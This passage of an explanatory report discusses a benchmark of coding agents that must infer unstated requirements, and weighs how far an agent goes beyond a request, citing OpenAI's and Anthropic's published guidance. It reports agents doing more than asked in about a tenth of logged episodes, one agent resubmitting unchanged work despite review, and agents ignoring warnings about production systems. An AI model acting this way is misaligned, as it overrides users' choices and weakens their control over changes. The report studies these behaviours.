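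GPT-5.6 Sol started with two requirements and never got further. It removed the duplicates Marek had reported, but a different symptom of the same fault appeared in the next review. Sol treated its own interpretation as correct and submitted the project unchanged twice.

### How far the results apply

The researchers designed every task to have missing requirements, so the results show how agents handle these gaps but not how often they occur. The researchers also checked whether the full and partial instructions led to different results on each task, though they could keep a task that failed this check if an agent had legitimately found the missing requirements itself. Tasks with the largest gaps may therefore be overrepresented.

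Real projects can contain more or less evidence of the requirement than these tasks do. A real payment system might include a comment warning about double charges, which the researchers would have removed. Or it might have no useful logs, in which case even a perfect agent couldn't infer the requirement.

The study has no human comparison either, so it is hard to tell how much of the shortfall comes from weaknesses in the models and how much from the difficulty of the puzzles. An experienced engineer who received Marek's message and the same files might also miss two or three of the requirements.

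The frontier models tested were three GPT-5.6 models and five from Chinese companies. The study included no GPT-6 models and no frontier models from Anthropic or Google, and newer models may infer more. The main comparisons are otherwise fairly reliable. When the researchers ran the full evaluation three times for two of the models, the average share of requirements met varied by less than five percentage points.

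A more serious limitation is that the tests check only the five requirements. An agent that met all five and also rewrote half the project would get full marks. Because TiGanEval doesn't penalise agents for doing too much, a model trained on it might learn to add whatever could conceivably be useful. Developers object to that as well. In the logs Tang and colleagues studied, the agent did more than the developer had asked in about a tenth of the episodes.

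### How far should an agent go beyond the request?

The checkout case is the best argument for going beyond the request. The user asked for a fix based on a wrong idea of the cause, and the agent had access to the logs that showed the mistake. A professional programmer who noticed those logs and built the retry module anyway would probably be blamed for the double charges.

The argument for restraint is that an agent can also be wrong about what the user needs, since users may have reasons for their choices that appear nowhere in the project. Users have to review everything the agent adds, and they can't predict what a request will change if the agent regularly does more than they ask.

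OpenAI acknowledges both concerns in its Model Spec, the public document that describes how its models should behave. OpenAI (2025) told its models to consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent, and to ask questions where appropriate. In October 2026, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a new version and explained that models increasingly need to exercise judgment in situations their instructions don't address.

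According to a passage quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a model that follows instructions only literally fails in the cases its users didn't anticipate, which is where they most need its abilities. But if the model "privately decides what someone 'really' wants", it replaces the user's judgment with its own. OpenAI says the model should consider how the user would react to relevant information and raise that information when appropriate. It shouldn't treat its prediction of the user's decision as a decision the user has already made.

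*Claude's Constitution*, by Askell and Carlsmith, gives similar guidance for Anthropic's models. Claude should interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". It should consider the user's final goals, such as having the whole program work, and standards the user might never think to mention, such as staying in the same programming language. If Claude notices other bugs while fixing one, it should point them out but not necessarily fix them. It should ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous, but not more often than necessary on simple tasks.

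Both companies' guidance seems to support adding protection against double charges, since this is part of making the requested retry work. The agent can tell the user about it in a sentence. If the agent also found that the shop rounded sales tax incorrectly, Anthropic's guidance would favour reporting the error and fixing it only if the user asked.

These two cases differ in what a wrong guess would cost. Let p be the probability that the user wants an addition, A the cost of making it if the user doesn't want it, and O the cost of leaving it out if the user does. If the agent can't ask, it should make the addition when

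p > A / (A + O)

Suppose an unnecessary check for earlier charges takes ten minutes to review and remove, while leaving out a needed one leads to 20 hours of refunds and apologies. The agent should add the check if there is even a 1% chance that the user wants it (10 ÷ 1,210 ≈ 0.8%). But if an unwanted redesign of the checkout page would take an hour to undo, and a missing one only five minutes to request, the agent should be more than 92% sure that the user wants the redesign before starting it (60 ÷ 65).

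The rule works only if the agent estimates the consequences sensibly. Ji and colleagues found that warnings about shared or production systems barely changed how often agents went ahead, which suggests that agents may underweight serious mistakes. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) lists precautions that limit the harm from a wrong guess, including preferring reversible actions, keeping actions in proportion to the goal and avoiding bad surprises. The October version makes controlling side effects a default that users can explicitly override, a change that Mowshowitz regrets.

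An agent can also report what it has inferred without acting on it. In the checkout example, it could tell the user that most timed-out payments had gone through and ask whether to check for an earlier charge. Most users would answer immediately. TiGanEval gives no credit for such a warning. Its simulated user has instructions to treat the agent's statements as unconfirmed claims and not to list requirements it hasn't observed. The benchmark is therefore a good test of whether agents can find requirements by themselves, but a poor guide to when they should speak to the user first.

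Mowshowitz criticises many of the new examples in OpenAI's spec for having obvious answers, which makes them little help in difficult cases. One difficult case in Marek's task is what to do with a baseline's records when someone deletes the baseline. The recorded runs show that the program must delete them too, but an engineer could reasonably conclude from Marek's request for "a record we can audit" that they should survive. Wrongly keeping the records would make the Monday figures misleading until somebody notices, but wrongly deleted records may be gone for good, so a real agent should ask Marek before building the deletion.
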